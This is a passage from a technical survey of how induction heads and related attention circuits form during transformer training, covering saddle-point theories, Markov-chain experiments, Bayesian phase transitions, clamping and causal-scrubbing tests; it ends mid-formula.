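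The remainder was still far from readable. In a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, and even after Turner and colleagues set aside the statistically uncertain cases, tens of millions remained in the whole model. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better ranking of the weights would not help much and that the problem is the choice of units. If the model handles tokens by language or part of speech, for instance, a single connection between two such groups would appear in their tables as thousands of connections between individual tokens.

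Another option is to train a model from the start with most of its weights at zero. Its circuits are easier to isolate, but the model loses some ability. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication in which the small, readable circuits from such a model did not always reflect what the model computed.

A large virtual weight shows that one part could affect another, but not that it does so on real text or that the effect is useful. The composition score has the same limitation because it depends only on the weights. In the two-layer model it pointed to the right heads, but showing that they were induction heads also required looking at their attention patterns on random tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes much of the interference, but it also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the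 same time.

Comparing checkpoints requires the same care. Turner and colleagues scored only the finished model, but superposition should affect every stage of training. A virtual weight that grows between two checkpoints may be part of a new circuit, or an unrelated feature may have moved to an overlapping direction. An idle weight may also become active, because its effect is small only while the model assigns its target a low probability, and unusual text or further training could raise that probability.

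## Theories of why cooperating attention heads form suddenly

The weights of a finished model can show that two heads make up an induction circuit, but not why the circuit appeared when it did, or why it appeared so fast. The simplest explanation starts from the fact that each head is useless without the other. Let $\delta$ be the strength with which a first-layer head attends to the previous token, and $\beta$ the strength with which a second-layer head matches the current token against the records that the first head writes. (In the hand-built example, $\beta$ was the whole match score, which depended on both heads. From here on it describes the second head alone.) If the two strengths help only in combination, the loss near the start of training is

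$$L = L_0 - c\,\beta\delta .$$

### Starting near a saddle

At $\beta=\delta=0$ this surface is level, but it is not a minimum. The loss falls if both strengths move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so the point is a saddle. Gradient descent changes each strength at a rate set by the other:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=c\,\delta,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}=c\,\beta .$$

If both start at the same small value $\varepsilon$, both grow as $\varepsilon e^{ct}$. With $c=0.01$ per step and $\varepsilon=0.001$, they take about 690 steps to reach 1, and the last doubling, from 0.5 to 1, takes about 69 of them. The fall in the loss is concentrated even more towards the end because the loss depends on the product of the two. After 345 steps, half the total, the loss has completed 0.1% of its fall, and three quarters of the fall comes in the last 69 steps.

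The growth rate is the same at step 600 as at step 10, so a plot of $\log\beta$ would be a straight line, with no change at the drop. Starting from values ten times smaller would delay the drop by only 230 steps.

Theorists first studied this behaviour in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear step in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training adjusts each matrix separately, and multiplying them together creates saddles in the loss. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that if the starting weights have variance $w^{-\gamma}$ in a network of width $w$, then for large $w$ the network starts very close to a global minimum when $\gamma<1$ and close to a saddle when $\gamma>1$. They conjectured that when the starting weights are extremely small, training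 passes near a series of saddles, each corresponding to a linear map of higher rank than the last. They proved a theorem about the path between the first two.

The resulting loss curve looks like a staircase. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes long stretches with very little progress, each ending in a sharp transition as the network learns a new feature. Real training is noisier because it estimates the gradient from small random batches. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues report in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) that this noise does not fundamentally alter the pattern. They also found that random movement along a direction peaks before the network has completely learned the corresponding feature.

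The saddle has two gaps as an account of induction heads. First, the surface is symmetric, so making both strengths negative lowers the loss just as well as making both positive. A network that started with small random values would move toward negative strengths about half the time, yet transformers build induction heads reliably. Second, the argument takes $c$ as given, so it can't predict how long the wait should be for a particular task. Filling these gaps requires a task simple enough for an exact calculation.

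### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a transformer on sequences from Markov chains, random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a transition matrix, a ten-by-ten table of these probabilities. Before training, they drew $K$ matrices at random and kept them fixed. Every training sequence came from one of the $K$ chains and was up to 256 states long. The transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and a residual stream of 64 dimensions.

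A predictor can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. With either count, it can rely on the sequence alone or use the sequence to recognise which of the $K$ chains generated it. The trained transformers used all four of these strategies.

| Strategy | How it predicts the next state | Circuit in the trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | From how often each state has occurred in the sequence | First head averages over the sequence; first MLP layer converts the average into a prediction |
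| 2-Gen | From what has followed the current state so far | Previous-token head and induction head |
| 1-Mem | Recognises the chain from single-state frequencies, then recalls its transition matrix | First head averages over the sequence; both MLP layers combine the average with the current state |
| 2-Mem | Recognises the chain from the frequencies of pairs, then recalls its transition matrix | Previous-token head; first MLP layer encodes each pair; second head averages the codes; second MLP layer decodes the average |

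For 2-Gen, the ideal prediction is

$$\hat\pi(\tau\mid\mu)=\frac{m_{\tau\mu}+1}{n_\mu+10},$$

where $n_\mu$ counts earlier occurrences of the current state $\mu$, and $m_{\tau\mu}$ counts how many of them $\tau$ followed. If the current state has occurred 25 times and state 7 came next on 10 of those occasions, state 7 gets 11/35, or 31%. If state 7 makes up 30 of the 256 states so far, 1-Gen gives it 12%, whatever the current state is.

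The two generalising strategies work on any chain. The two memorising strategies work only on the $K$ chains from training, but they do better on those. With 128 chains, ideal 2-Mem is close to its best after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to do comparably well.

Nearly every network began with 1-Gen. With few chains, it then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With many chains, the loss plateaued and then dropped abruptly to the level of 2-Gen. For intermediate $K$, the network made the same abrupt change to 2-Gen but later drifted into 2-Mem and lost its ability to handle new chains. When $K$ was large enough for 2-Gen to appear, the time it took to appear did not depend on $K$.

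### Circuits and task vectors

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by dividing the transformer into 23 connections, ablating one at a time, and measuring how much the predictions changed. They then tested the connections that mattered by ablating all the others together, and adjusted the circuit by adding or removing single connections.

The 2-Gen circuit worked like an induction head, except that the second head's queries, keys and values all came mainly through the first MLP layer, which an induction head does not need. A composition score calculated from the two heads' matrices alone would therefore miss much of the connection between them.

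In 2-Mem, the first head again attends to the previous state, but the second head does no matching. It averages over the whole sequence:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the code that the first MLP layer assigns to a pair of neighbouring states, and $\psi$ is what the second MLP layer computes. The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, a compact summary of which chain produced the sequence.

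The pair code has to be nonlinear. The sequences ABABAB… and AABBAABB… both consist half of As and half of Bs, but they contain different pairs. If the code for a pair were a vector for the first state plus a vector for the second, its average would be the same for both sequences, and the information about pairs would be lost. The circuit therefore needs an MLP layer before the averaging.

Gibson and colleagues confirmed the role of the task vector with a patching test. They took a network trained on 128 chains, ran it on sequences from one chain, stored the second head's output, and inserted that output into runs on sequences from another chain. The network then predicted with the first chain's transition matrix, applied to the current state of the second sequence. They also found with linear decoders that, when $K$ was small enough for the size of the stream, the vectors mainly encoded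 which chain had generated the sequence, not the pair frequencies.

The traced 2-Mem circuit is less complete than the table suggests. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the circuit alone did not reproduce the performance well, and adding single connections helped only slightly. The patch still worked in these networks, so the evidence for the task vector is stronger than the evidence for the exact connections around it.

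Task vectors can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model with pair codes, an average and a decoder, but no induction head. It predicted new chains as well as ideal 2-Gen when it was trained on very many chains and its task vector had about 100 dimensions or more, enough for every entry of a transition matrix. A full transformer whose second head could only average went through the same four phases once its residual stream was wide enough. Good predictions on new chains therefore don't prove that a model has an induction head.

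### A tilted plateau and a cliff

For the sudden change from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to something they could solve. They removed the MLP layers, gave each head's output its own part of the stream, and supplied unlimited new chains so that memorising could not help. Because the ten states are statistically interchangeable, whole matrices of weights collapse to single numbers. The output becomes a weighted mixture of four predictions:

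$$\hat\pi=w_A\,x_N+w_B\,(\text{head 1's average})+w_C\,(\text{head 2's average})+w_D\,(\text{both in sequence}).$$

The first term predicts that the last state, $x_N$, will repeat. The reduced model still went through a plateau and a sharp drop. Only two quantities in its attention layers changed appreciably during training: $\delta$, which gives the previous position extra weight in the first head, and $\beta$, which multiplies the match in the second.

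Repeating the last state is usually a poor prediction, so $w_A$ soon falls to zero. With $\beta=\delta=0$, both heads average evenly, the other three terms all reproduce 1-Gen, and each has a weight of one third. This is the plateau. A rough calculation that replaces every sum by its expected value finds the saddle again. Gibson and colleagues kept the small terms that such a calculation discards, and found

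$$L\approx L_{\text{1-Gen}}-c_\beta\,\beta(1+\delta)-c_\delta\,\delta,\qquad c_\beta\approx w_C\,I\,\frac{H_N}{N},\qquad c_\delta\approx w_B\,\frac{F_1}{N}.$$

The product $\beta\delta$ is still there, but each strength now also has a weak reason of its own to grow.

For $\delta$, the reason is that states are slightly more likely than chance to return after two steps. In this experiment's random matrices, a state picked at random returns two steps later with an average probability of 10.8%, compared with 10% if all ten states were equally likely. The excess, which appears in the formula as $F_1=9/110\approx0.08$, arises because the random draw gives some states a high chance of repeating themselves. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a typical earlier state, so some extra attention to it helps. The gain is of order $1/N$ because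 one position among $N$ barely changes an average.

For $\beta$, the reason is that an even average already contains a little information about the previous state. At position $i$, the first head averages over all states so far, so the immediately preceding state contributes $1/i$ of the total. At positions holding a state that tends to follow the current one, the average therefore contains slightly more of the current state than elsewhere, and a second head that matches on this excess does slightly better. Summing $1/i$ over all positions gives the harmonic number $H_N\approx\log N+0.58$, so the gain is of order $\log N/N$. The factor $I$ measures how much the next state depends on the current one and is positive whenever there is any dependence. A companion term could have either sign, but it was numerically negligible for these chains.

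With the weights at one third, the strengths start to grow at constant rates:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad\frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

The plateau therefore slopes slightly towards the induction head. This answers the question about signs and means that training does not depend on a lucky fluctuation. The main push on $\delta$ comes through the path with weight $w_B$, which runs from the first head straight to the output, even though the finished circuit does not use this path.

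Steady growth turns into a sudden drop because of the softmax. In the reduced model, the share of the first head's attention that falls on the previous position is

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+i-1}.$$

At position 1,000, this share is 0.3% for $\delta=1$, 13% for $\delta=5$ and 89% for $\delta=9$. Over most of that range, each additional unit of $\delta$ has a larger effect than the last. A sharper record makes matching more useful, so $\beta$ grows faster, and better matching makes $\delta$ grow faster. Gibson and colleagues mapped the loss as a function of the two strengths and found a nearly level basin around the origin, with a cliff where both reach a magnitude of about one.

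### Testing the tilt

If the tendency to return after two steps drives the early growth of $\delta$, removing it should change the shape of the growth curve. After generating each sequence, Gibson and colleagues redrew its second-to-last state at random, which destroyed the two-step correlation but kept the long-range structure. The strength $\beta$ should still grow in proportion to time $t$. $\delta$ would then grow only through its coupling to $\beta$, so its growth rate would also be proportional to $t$, and $\delta$ should grow as $t^2$. In the reduced model, $\delta$ grew as $t$ with the original data and as $t^2$ with the altered data, as predicted.

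The time to form the circuit should depend mainly on $\beta$, which grows faster, and should therefore scale as

$$\tau\sim\frac{N}{\log N}.$$

Increasing the sequence length from 256 states to 1,024 should multiply the wait by 3.2. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this scaling in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without the first MLP layer, training both on the final prediction only. When a network learns from every position, as language models do, the theory also averages over all the shorter contexts. The wait then scales as $N/(\log N)^2$, and the same increase in length multiplies it by 2.6.

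Influence measurements on training data also suggest slow accumulation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the formation of induction heads to individual training samples. The influential samples were spread evenly over training, although the induction score jumped between steps 1,400 and 1,500. Within that window, influential samples from much earlier or later could replace the original ones, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the window's samples were masked. This is evidence against a special batch triggering the jump, but it does not distinguish between the two theories, because steady drift along a tilted plateau and exponential growth away from a saddle would both produce this pattern.

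The scaling law has clear limits. Gibson and colleagues restored learned embeddings, full attention matrices and an MLP readout, and it survived as long as they used plain stochastic gradient descent and represented position by a number added to each attention score. Three other choices disturbed it:

- AdamW, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a weak slope no longer means slow progress. With training at every position, the formation time became roughly independent of $N$.
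- Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, broke the scaling in a way the theory does not explain.
- With small starting weights, neither $\beta$ nor $\delta$ followed the simple growth laws.

The last exception is related to the saddle explanation. In a full network, $\beta$ is a product of several weight matrices, as in a deep linear network, and its growth depends on how large they are at the start. Jacot and colleagues expected training to move between saddles when the starting weights are small.

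These limits matter because the transformer that showed the four phases used AdamW, rotary encoding and training at every position. The theory explains the drop in the reduced model in detail, but for the original transformer it offers a plausible mechanism without a correct formula for the timing.

The direction of the tilt also depends on the data. By the formula for $c_\delta$, chains whose states rarely recur after two steps would make $F_1$ negative, so the first push on $\delta$ would point away from the previous token. The coupling to $\beta$ could still reverse this push later. Words in ordinary text are not interchangeable as the ten states are, so the same small correlation may not help language models leave their plateau.

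### Competition between circuits

The abrupt change to 2-Gen happened only in networks trained on enough chains. Gibson and colleagues put the threshold, $K_1^*$, at about 94 chains. They counted a network as having an induction head if its average matching attention exceeded 0.45 at any point in training. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed the circuit early, and the others still lacked it after 50,000 steps.

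Their explanation is a race. Suppose the output mixes the predictions of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat\pi\approx\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b .$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The gradient that improves $a$ is multiplied by $\vartheta$, and the gradient that improves $b$ is multiplied by $1-\vartheta$, so when $\vartheta$ is 0.9, the factor for $b$ is a ninth of the factor for $a$. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would have been better in the end. Memorising takes longer as $K$ grows, but forming the induction head does not, so above some value of $K$ the induction head forms first.

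Gibson and colleagues tested this with two interventions. In the first, they multiplied the gradient on the first head's attention to the previous state by 0.1 and left the forward computation unchanged. This slowed the formation of the induction circuit and roughly doubled $K_1^*$. In the second, they fed the second MLP layer a learned vector that identified the true chain. This sped up memorising and raised $K_1^*$ about tenfold. Each intervention had little effect on how quickly the other circuit formed.

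The first result is more informative, although its effect is smaller. Changing a gradient does not change what the network can represent, so limited capacity could not explain the shift. The second intervention gives the network information it would otherwise have to infer, so it changes the problem as well as the speed of learning.

Circuits that carry out the same rule can compete too. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines how the starting weights affect which circuit wins in a three-layer attention-only transformer that can form three different induction circuits. The paper identifies the winner by rebuilding the trained network with one circuit at a time and comparing the losses. The experiment kept the weights on a seven-dimensional surface throughout training, so it shows the competition under very controlled conditions.

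Above $K_1^*$, the induction head wins the race but may not last. The network can still lower its training loss by memorising, and between the two thresholds it eventually does. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of 2-Gen until the training loss fell below what 2-Gen can achieve, and fitted it with

$$\Delta\tau_K\propto(K_2^*-K)^{-2},\qquad K_2^*\approx7000 .$$

According to this fit, compared with 1,000 chains, generalisation lasts four times as long with 4,000 and 36 times as long with 6,000. Above about 7,000, it should last indefinitely. A second estimate used the fraction of chains that the network memorised, which declined once $K$ passed about 256 and would reach zero near 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, so their rough agreement is better evidence that a limit exists than of exactly where it is.

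The second threshold seems to depend on capacity rather than speed. In the minimal task-vector model, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the corresponding limit about tenfold, while the depth of the part that encodes pairs made almost no difference. The difficulty apparently lies in storing thousands of transition matrices and retrieving the right one, not in recognising the chain. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether the switch from memorising to generalising reflects a race or a capacity limit, and in this setting it can reflect either, depending on the threshold.

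### A threshold in the amount of data

The work above follows one network through training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead calculated which attention pattern a given amount of data favours, whether or not an optimiser finds it. They studied only the copying step, which the first head in an induction circuit performs. Their network has a single attention head, receives $L$ random tokens and has to output, at every position, the token before it. Because the network is trained directly to copy, the head can learn to do so without a second head.

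Their approach is Bayesian. It begins with a probability distribution over the weights before any training, the prior, and updates it on $P$ training sequences. The result is a distribution over attention patterns $G$ of the form

$$p(G\mid\text{data})\propto e^{-S(G)} .$$

The most probable pattern is the one with the lowest $S$, which physicists call the action. It has two main parts. One is lower for patterns that predict the labels well, and it gains influence as $P$ grows. The other is higher for patterns that require large weights. Because all positions play the same role, Lavie and colleagues could write the pattern as a mixture of two:

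$$G=\eta\,E+\kappa\,C .$$

Here $E$ is the attention pattern that weights every position equally, $C$ is the pattern that attends only to the previous position, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are their strengths.

With softmax attention, each row of attention weights must sum to one, so a single number can describe how strongly the head copies. The action then has two minima, one close to even attention and one at copying. More data makes the copying minimum deeper. In the main example, the two are equally deep at about 300 training sequences, and beyond that the best pattern switches suddenly from near-even attention to copying. This is a first-order phase transition, like water freezing.

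The jump is sharp because a large factor $\Lambda$ multiplies the action. If two minima differ by $\Delta s$ before this multiplication, the shallower one is $e^{-\Lambda\Delta s}$ times as probable as the deeper one. With $\Lambda=1000$, a difference of 0.01 makes the deeper minimum about 22,000 times as probable, so a small change in their relative depths can take a minimum from very improbable to very probable.

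One can see roughly where the threshold should lie. To pick out one position among $L$, the score for that position must exceed the others by an amount of order $\log L$, and the prior's penalty grows with the square of the score. The benefit of copying, measured on the same scale, grows as $P/L$. The two balance at

$$P^*\sim L\,(\ln L)^2 ,$$

so going from 25 tokens to 100 requires about eight times as much data.

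Linear attention, which uses the raw scores without a softmax, behaves differently. For small $P$, the best pattern ignores the context. At about 23 sequences, according to the theory, even attention begins to grow continuously from zero. A simple model of such a change is

$$s(m)=\frac r2m^2+\frac u4m^4,\qquad u>0,$$

whose minimum is at $m=0$ while $r$ is positive and moves out to $\pm\sqrt{-r/u}$ once $r$ turns negative. This is a second-order transition. Copying takes over later, starting at around 322 sequences, through a crossover, meaning a smooth change with no singular point.

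Lavie and colleagues compared these predictions with networks trained by the optimiser Adam and with a method that samples directly from the Bayesian distribution. Both closely matched the predictions, including the drop in loss near 300 sequences for softmax attention. Every Adam run with softmax attention reached the best minimum, but some runs with linear attention can stop in poorer ones, so the reported results for linear attention come only from runs that reached the best.

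A copying head can appear abruptly without any partner, and replacing softmax attention with linear attention is enough to make copying emerge gradually. Gibson and colleagues also attribute the abrupt change they observed to the softmax. Cooperation between heads explains why neither head gains much at first, but it may not be the main reason the final change is so abrupt.

The Bayesian theory also makes strong simplifications. It assumes an embedding of unlimited dimension, strong regularisation, and tokens drawn independently at random, and its head can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Lavie and colleagues say the natural next step is to study a two-layer transformer that attends only to earlier positions, but they do not settle whether the transition would be of the same kind in that model.

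### Two meanings of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition in the strict sense exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, where some measurable quantity no longer varies smoothly with a control parameter. The theory of Lavie and colleagues meets this definition, with the amount of data as the control parameter and a factor multiplying the action that goes to infinity. However, each point on their curves is a separate network at the end of its training, so the jump at 300 sequences is between networks, much like a jump between models of different size.

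Gibson and colleagues define a phase as a region on a map of $K$ against training time where the network's predictions resemble one of the four strategies. The change from 1-Gen to 2-Gen happens inside a single network. Its loss surface is smooth, and with small enough training steps $\beta$ and $\delta$ would pass through every intermediate value as the loss drops. The law for the formation time does not make this change a phase transition in the strict sense. Lavie and colleagues point out, about a related result on linear transformers, that an exact law for timescales is equally compatible with a crossover. The diverging time near $K_2^*$ looks more like a phase transition in the physicists' sense, but the evidence for it is a fit to networks of one finite size.

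The difference affects what researchers could detect in advance. Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition comes without warning, since a network trained on slightly too little data shows no trace of the copying pattern that slightly more would have produced. They contrast this with second-order transitions, where fluctuations grow as the threshold approaches. Their conclusion concerns networks retrained on more data. During training on the tilted plateau, $\beta$ and $\delta$ grow from the first steps, so someone who knew to measure them could follow the circuit's formation long before the loss dropped.

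## Experiments that interfere with the formation of induction heads

Researchers can test whether a new circuit caused a change in behaviour by altering how the circuit forms and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. They have done this most thoroughly for induction heads, starting with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through one training run each. The full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The others were small, with one to six layers, and some had no MLP layers.

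### The same window in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The later token should be easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It then rose over a short period of training to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, whatever the size of the model. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

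Induction heads also formed in this window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although the paper's description of the small models puts it at about 1 to 3 billion. The overall loss curve was convex everywhere except at the bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, had neither the bump nor the jump in the score.

Predictions for individual words changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became much better at completing "The Durs" with "leys", because the name had occurred before. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

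Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints for the small models over about 10 billion tokens, so they could see the changes line up closely. For the full-scale models they had about 15, each at twice as many steps as the one before. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, which is about the narrowest window these checkpoints could show. The two changes could therefore have happened at different points in the large models' training and still have seemed simultaneous.

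Even if induction heads formed at exactly the same time as the improvement, other mechanisms might account for much of it. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the model first learns to pass information between layers through the residual stream at this point, in which case induction heads may be only one of several mechanisms that appear together.

### Smeared keys

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit would be easier to build. Instead of relying on an earlier head to record the previous token, the modified model mixes each token's key with the key of the token before it:

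$$k_j\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The "smeared" key at B in "A B C A" contains information about A, so a single head can do the matching.

If induction heads drive the jump in in-context learning, the modified one-layer models should show it too, and they did. In modified two-layer models, the jump came earlier than in unmodified ones. The paper says the same of larger models but presents measurements only for one and two layers.

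Olsson and colleagues trained each modified model in exactly the same way as its control. The learning rate of the small models was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside their window, but this rise cannot explain why two models with the same schedule changed at different times. However, smeared keys give every head direct access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could also benefit other mechanisms.

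Ablation supplied the most direct evidence. In the small attention-only models, removing induction heads showed that almost all in-context learning came from them, from the start of the window to the end of training. In small models with MLP layers the heads clearly contributed, but it was harder to say how much, since attention and MLP layers may produce some in-context learning jointly. One induction head in a six-layer model even had the opposite effect on the score. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

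| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model matched more than identical tokens. One test used lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, whereas a head that ignored type would have put roughly a quarter there. The same head also matched repeated random tokens. These few chosen examples show that an induction head can follow quite an abstract relation, but not how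 much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

### Fixing one part of the circuit during training

Smeared keys bypass the previous-token head but do not show which parts of the circuit delay learning. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested the parts separately. They gave a two-layer attention-only transformer two handwritten characters with labels, followed by a third character to label. For "A 0 B 1 A", the correct answer was 0. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not solve the task by memorising them.

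Their method, called clamping, replaces chosen activations with ideal values at every step of training, while the remaining weights learn as usual. Copying in trained weights gave misleading results, because the second layer learned much faster when it and the copied first layer came from the same random starting point. Networks with different starting points write the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so a second layer paired with a first layer from another starting point must first learn which directions to read from.

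Clamping different parts changed the learning curve as follows.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Long plateau, then a sharp drop |
| Attention of one first-layer head to the previous token | Everything else | Nearly the same plateau and drop |
| All that the first layer supplies to the circuit | Matching and copying | Drop remains but takes little more than a third as long |
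| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop about a quarter as long as the original |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The induction head's attention to the correct label | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact to produce the drop: the first layer's record of the previous token, the matching, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier explanations had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy. Having more kinds of character in the data slowed the matching, while having more labels slowed the copying.

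A third part makes the plateau much longer. When three strengths help only as a product, each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three have the same value $x$, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=c\,x^2,\qquad t=\frac1c\left(\frac1\varepsilon-1\right),$$

where $t$ is the time to grow from $\varepsilon$ to 1. With the values that gave about 690 steps for two strengths, $c=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, three need 99,900. The last doubling takes only 100 of those steps, so the drop is also sharper compared with the wait. Real networks do not start with three equal and tiny strengths, and the weak early pushes that Gibson and colleagues identified would shorten the wait. Still, the calculation explains why fixing one part can save so much time.

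*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found three parts, using a different method. It reduced the training of a small transformer to 19 numbers, of which three grew large. One made each label attend to the item before it, another matched the final item to the correct label, and the third sent that label to the output. When the other 16 were removed, the induction head still formed, slightly faster than before.

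Singh and colleagues also tried clamping an imperfect match. They fixed a second-layer head so that it gave, for example, 70% of its attention to the right label and 30% to the wrong one, a difference of 0.4. As they lowered this difference from 1 to 0, the loss went from a fast exponential decline to a slow one, and finally back to a plateau followed by a drop. A partly working match was therefore enough to remove the plateau. When the head attended only to the wrong label, the loss again declined exponentially, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

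### Heads that add, parts that multiply

The finished network had several induction heads that contributed to the same task. The strongest achieved 98% accuracy with all other second-layer heads switched off. With only the strongest switched off, the others together also achieved about 98%. Removing any of the weaker heads made almost no difference, although some of them could do much of the task alone.

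When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one after another, the loss fell with each addition. They then trained new networks with only one second-layer head active. Every head could learn the task, though somewhat later than the full network, and the loss in each run still had a plateau and a sharp drop. So the drop does not require several heads to appear at once. The heads' contributions add up, but within each circuit the contributions of recording, matching and copying multiply, which makes the loss fall suddenly.

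Clamping the match from the start of training showed that copying by itself is learned smoothly. Checkpoints from a normal run would not have revealed this. When Singh and colleagues gave each such checkpoint a perfect match, the loss still dropped suddenly across checkpoints, as if copying were itself made of interacting parts. In normal training, copying improves slowly until the match works, so its progress also depends on the match, and clamping removes that dependence.

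The ablations also showed that the standard account of the circuit is incomplete. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and five did other things. Singh and colleagues removed each group in turn while preserving either the second layer's attention pattern or the values it could copy.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
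|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mattered for finding the label, as expected. But the other five heads mattered for what the second layer copied, which in the standard account comes directly from the token's embedding. Composition scores calculated from the weights also showed the main connections, but much less clearly than these ablations did.

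These experiments all used a network small enough to train on a laptop in seven minutes and a task that only in-context learning can solve. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) says it is still unclear when and why the heads form in models trained on ordinary text.

### A strict test of the standard account

The standard account turned out to be incomplete even in a small language model. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a demanding test of explanations. If an explanation implies that some of a model's internal activity is irrelevant, replacing it with activity from an unrelated text should not change the model's behaviour. The method tests whether everything outside the explanation can be ignored, whereas ablation usually tests whether a part matters.

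*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, using words after which induction tends to help. The model's normal loss was 0.160. When the induction heads received an unrelated text, it rose to 0.213, so the heads were responsible for an improvement of 0.053. The test then measured how much of this improvement survived under the standard account, which makes three claims:

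- The induction head copies information that comes only from a token's own embedding. Enforcing this preserved 90% of the improvement.
- Its keys depend only on the record from the previous-token head. This preserved 79%.
- Its queries depend only on the current token's embedding. This preserved 51%.

Enforcing all three together preserved just 35%, leaving the loss at about 0.194.

Two effects explained much of the missing share. Some first-layer heads attended to the current token and its earlier copies, which changed how the model represented that token. The induction heads also used the last three tokens rather than only one, so a text of the form "X A B … X A" gave a stronger match than "A B … A". Allowing for these effects raised the preserved share to 86%. A looser account, which left more of the first layer untouched, reached 91%.

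This extra information still reached the output through the same induction heads, which still looked for an earlier match, so the result does not undermine the standard account's claim that these heads perform induction. But it shows that an explanation can identify the right heads and the right rule and still omit most of how the heads apply it. Theories of formation that use one strength for the record and one for the match omit the same details, so they may miss some of what speeds up or delays induction heads in real text. Researchers have tested few other circuits this way. Rousell suggests in *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* that this is because the work is laborious and researchers have little incentive to undermine their own explanations.

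### Which heads carry few-shot learning

Another objection is that copying by induction heads does not explain few-shot learning, which is what many researchers mean by "in-context learning". In few-shot learning, a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model completes another. For example, the answer to "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which the model cannot copy because it does not appear in the prompt.

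*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose combined output represents the task, much like the task vectors in the Markov-chain experiments. In the model GPT-J, some but not all of these heads also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average. A head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

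$$S_{FV}(h)=P\big(y\mid\tilde p,\ h:=\bar h_{\text{task}}\big)-P\big(y\mid\tilde p\big),$$

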